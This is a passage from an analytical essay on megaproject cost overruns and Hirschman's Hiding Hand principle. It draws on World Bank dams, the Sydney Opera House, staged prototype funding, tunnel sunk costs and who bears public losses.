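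Counting benefits over a project's whole life makes more difference. *A Test of Hirschman's Hiding Hand Principle in World Bank-Financed Hydropower Projects* (Olasehinde-Williams and Jenkins, 2023) covers 43 dams over an assumed life of 40 years. Costs averaged 52% above estimates, but benefits averaged 89% above. Fourteen dams had large cost overruns but still produced net gains totaling $11.3 billion. Nine others overran and lost a total of $2.3 billion.

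In Flyvbjerg's study, the 84 dams with benefit data generated on average 11% less electricity than forecast, usually measured in their first year. Olasehinde-Williams and Jenkins instead measured what it would have cost to generate the electricity from fossil fuels. A dam can produce less power than planned and still be worth more than expected if fuel becomes expensive, but that would be luck rather than evidence of the ingenuity Hirschman had in mind. Olasehinde-Williams and Jenkins also acknowledge that the World Bank appraises its projects unusually carefully, so the dams they studied may have done better than most.

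Even if their results hold more widely, ignorance helps only when planners would otherwise correct their forecast of costs or benefits but not both. An accurate forecast of both would have approved the 14 successful dams and rejected the nine failures. Olasehinde-Williams and Jenkins similarly argue that funders who use reference class forecasting to raise the cost estimate, but ignore the likely spread of benefits, will reject some good projects. Funders can avoid this by using past records for benefits too, since those records already include whatever ingenuity managers usually show.

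### The Sydney Opera House

The Sydney Opera House opened ten years late and cost more than 14 times its announced budget, before adjusting for inflation, yet few Australians would now prefer that it had never been built. Deloitte's *Valuing 50 years of Australia's Icon* (2023) estimated its social value at A$11.4 billion and its original construction cost at about A$1 billion in today's money. According to AAP's *Opera house keeps golden touch as icon sails towards 50*, A$5 billion of the value comes from Australians who are glad the building exists, whether or not they visit.

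These figures make the original decision look better than it was. If the valuation counts only benefits from 2023 onward, discounting it to the opening in 1973 at Deloitte's own rate of 5% a year reduces A$11.4 billion to about A$1 billion, roughly what the building cost. But that amount excludes the benefits from the building's first 50 years, so it was probably still worth building.

An honest budget might have prevented the Sydney Opera House from being built. The essay *the sydney opera house exam question* quotes the project's engineer, Ove Arup, who believed that the work would probably never have gone ahead if it had not become irreversible before the premier, Joe Cahill, left office. The rush to reach that point also made the building more expensive, because builders had to demolish work worth millions of dollars. The case supports Hirschman less than it seems to, because his planners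 did not know the difficulties, whereas Cahill appears to have understated the cost deliberately.

Flyvbjerg argues in *What You Should Know About Megaprojects, and Why* (2014) that the real loss from the Sydney Opera House was the buildings its architect, Jørn Utzon, never went on to make. Utzon was 38 when he won the competition to design it. He left Australia in 1966, with the building unfinished, and Flyvbjerg blames the controversy for ruining Utzon's career. To show the size of the loss, Flyvbjerg asks readers to choose one building by Frank Gehry and imagine that none of the others existed.

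This loss is real and appears in no budget, but Flyvbjerg overstates it. Utzon later completed a church near Copenhagen and Kuwait's parliament building, both of which architects admire. Nobody can know what else he would have built, and if an honest budget had stopped the Opera House, he might have had fewer commissions. The argument is stronger against the way politicians managed the project than against building it. Flyvbjerg's better example is Gehry's Guggenheim Museum in Bilbao, which opened on time and on budget and shows that a daring building does not need a false estimate.

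One triumph is also weak evidence that starting projects on false figures is a good policy. Concorde was a prestige project of the same kind, and far fewer people defend it. A government that approves both projects on the same reasoning has to count both results when it judges that reasoning.

### Paying for a test first

A funder can often pay for a doubtful project in stages instead of refusing it or paying for all of it at once. The funder pays first for the cheapest test of the most doubtful assumption, and keeps the right to stop.

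Suppose a new vehicle would cost £100 million to develop and has a 10% chance of returning £600 million. Funding it outright would lose £40 million on average. But a £5 million prototype would pass its trials in 90% of cases where the vehicle would succeed and 20% of cases where it would fail. For 100 such vehicles, the table compares funding them all outright with building prototypes first and funding only the vehicles whose prototypes pass.

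| | Fund all 100 | Test first |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of prototypes | – | £500m |
| Vehicles fully funded | 100 | 27 |
| Cost of full funding | £10,000m | £2,700m |
| Successes | 10 | 9 |
| Returns | £6,000m | £5,400m |
| Average result per vehicle | −£40m | +£22m |

The test makes the vehicles worth funding because it ends most of the failures cheaply. A vehicle that passes has a one in three chance of success. The gain disappears if the test is uninformative, as with short test tracks, which developers of both successful and failed transport proposals have built. It also disappears if the funder is unwilling to stop after a failed trial. A funder who goes ahead with half of the vehicles that fail their trials would lose about £12 million per vehicle.

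The order of the tests matters too. Suppose the developer could spend £1 million to find out whether any city would sign a contract, and there is a 50% chance that none would. Asking the cities first and building the prototype only if one agrees costs £3.5 million on average, compared with about £5.3 million for building the prototype first. Hyperloop One built its prototype first and never won a contract.

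Hirschman wanted nearly the opposite. For the Hiding Hand to work, he wrote, people must be "caught" before the trouble appears, with too much money and prestige at stake to give up. He compared two British colonial projects in East Africa that ran into early financial trouble. Officials abandoned a scheme to grow groundnuts within a few years but kept the Owen Falls hydroelectric station in Uganda, which eventually found new customers, some in Kenya. Hirschman admitted that the station's survival did not prove the original investment had been wise.

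Hirschman's worry about giving up too early is reasonable. In the example, one good vehicle in ten fails its trials. If five in ten did, the average gain from testing first would fall from £22 million to £2 million. For projects whose problems show up early, he recommended starting with a pilot, run by an agency with a long-term commitment to it.

### Why a tunnel gains less

Engineers can answer most of the important questions about a vehicle by building a prototype before the large spending begins, as SpaceX did with its small first rocket. Ground surveys and trial borings help tunnel engineers in the same way, but some problems appear only after digging starts, and by then stopping saves little money.

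Suppose a tunnel is expected to cost £1 billion, and will bring benefits of £1.2 billion only if it is completed. After spending £600 million, the engineers discover that the remaining work will cost £1 billion instead of £400 million. The owner should still finish it, because spending another £1 billion brings £1.2 billion of benefits. But the whole project will have cost £1.6 billion, a loss of £400 million. Stopping would be better only if the remaining work cost more than £1.2 billion.

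Some promoters rely on this. In 2013 Willie Brown, a former mayor of San Francisco, defended a transport terminal that was about $300 million over budget by writing that "the first budget is really just a down payment". *What You Should Know About Megaprojects, and Why* reports that he advised digging a hole so big that the only choice was to find the money to fill it.

Formal checkpoints do little good at that stage. After several early overruns on the Opera House, the New South Wales parliament demanded a vote on every further 10% increase. According to *Policy and Planning for Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013), the votes made the building a subject of political fights and helped to drive Utzon out, but the overruns continued. The best time to stop a tunnel is before main construction. A railway's owner can also build it in sections that are each useful alone. Edinburgh could open its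 trams as far as York Place and decide about Newhaven later.

### Who bears the loss

Private investors and taxpayers can reasonably respond differently to the same odds. Investors choose their risks, can spread their money over many ventures and keep the profit when one succeeds. Taxpayers cannot opt out, but a national government can spread a loss thinly among them. The same tram project might therefore be reckless for a city but reasonable for a country. A £1 billion failure costs 30 million taxpayers about £33 each, while a £500 million failure costs a city of 200,000 households £2,500 each.

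The Channel Tunnel's overrun fell mainly on its private investors. In Denmark, taxpayers underwrote the debt for the Great Belt rail tunnel, whose cost overran by 120% in real terms. Flyvbjerg's *Survival of the Un-fittest* (2009) reports that the tunnel could never have paid for itself and that tolls from a nearby motorway bridge had to cover the gap. In Sydney, a lottery paid for much of the Opera House. Lottery players bought their tickets by choice, but most of them did not go to the opera.

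Poor odds become a problem when one group takes the profit and another takes the loss. Suppose the backers of the £100 million vehicle put in £10 million, and the government guarantees an interest-free loan for the rest. With no prototype test, the backers have a 10% chance of keeping £510 million after repaying the loan, so they gain £41 million on average. Taxpayers have a 90% chance of losing £90 million, an average loss of £81 million. The government would be right to refuse the guarantee, even though the backers have good reason to want the project.

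A city has less reason to refuse a tunnel that investors pay for entirely, even if the tunnel probably won't open. The city should still ask them to set aside enough money at the start to make the site safe if their funding runs out halfway.
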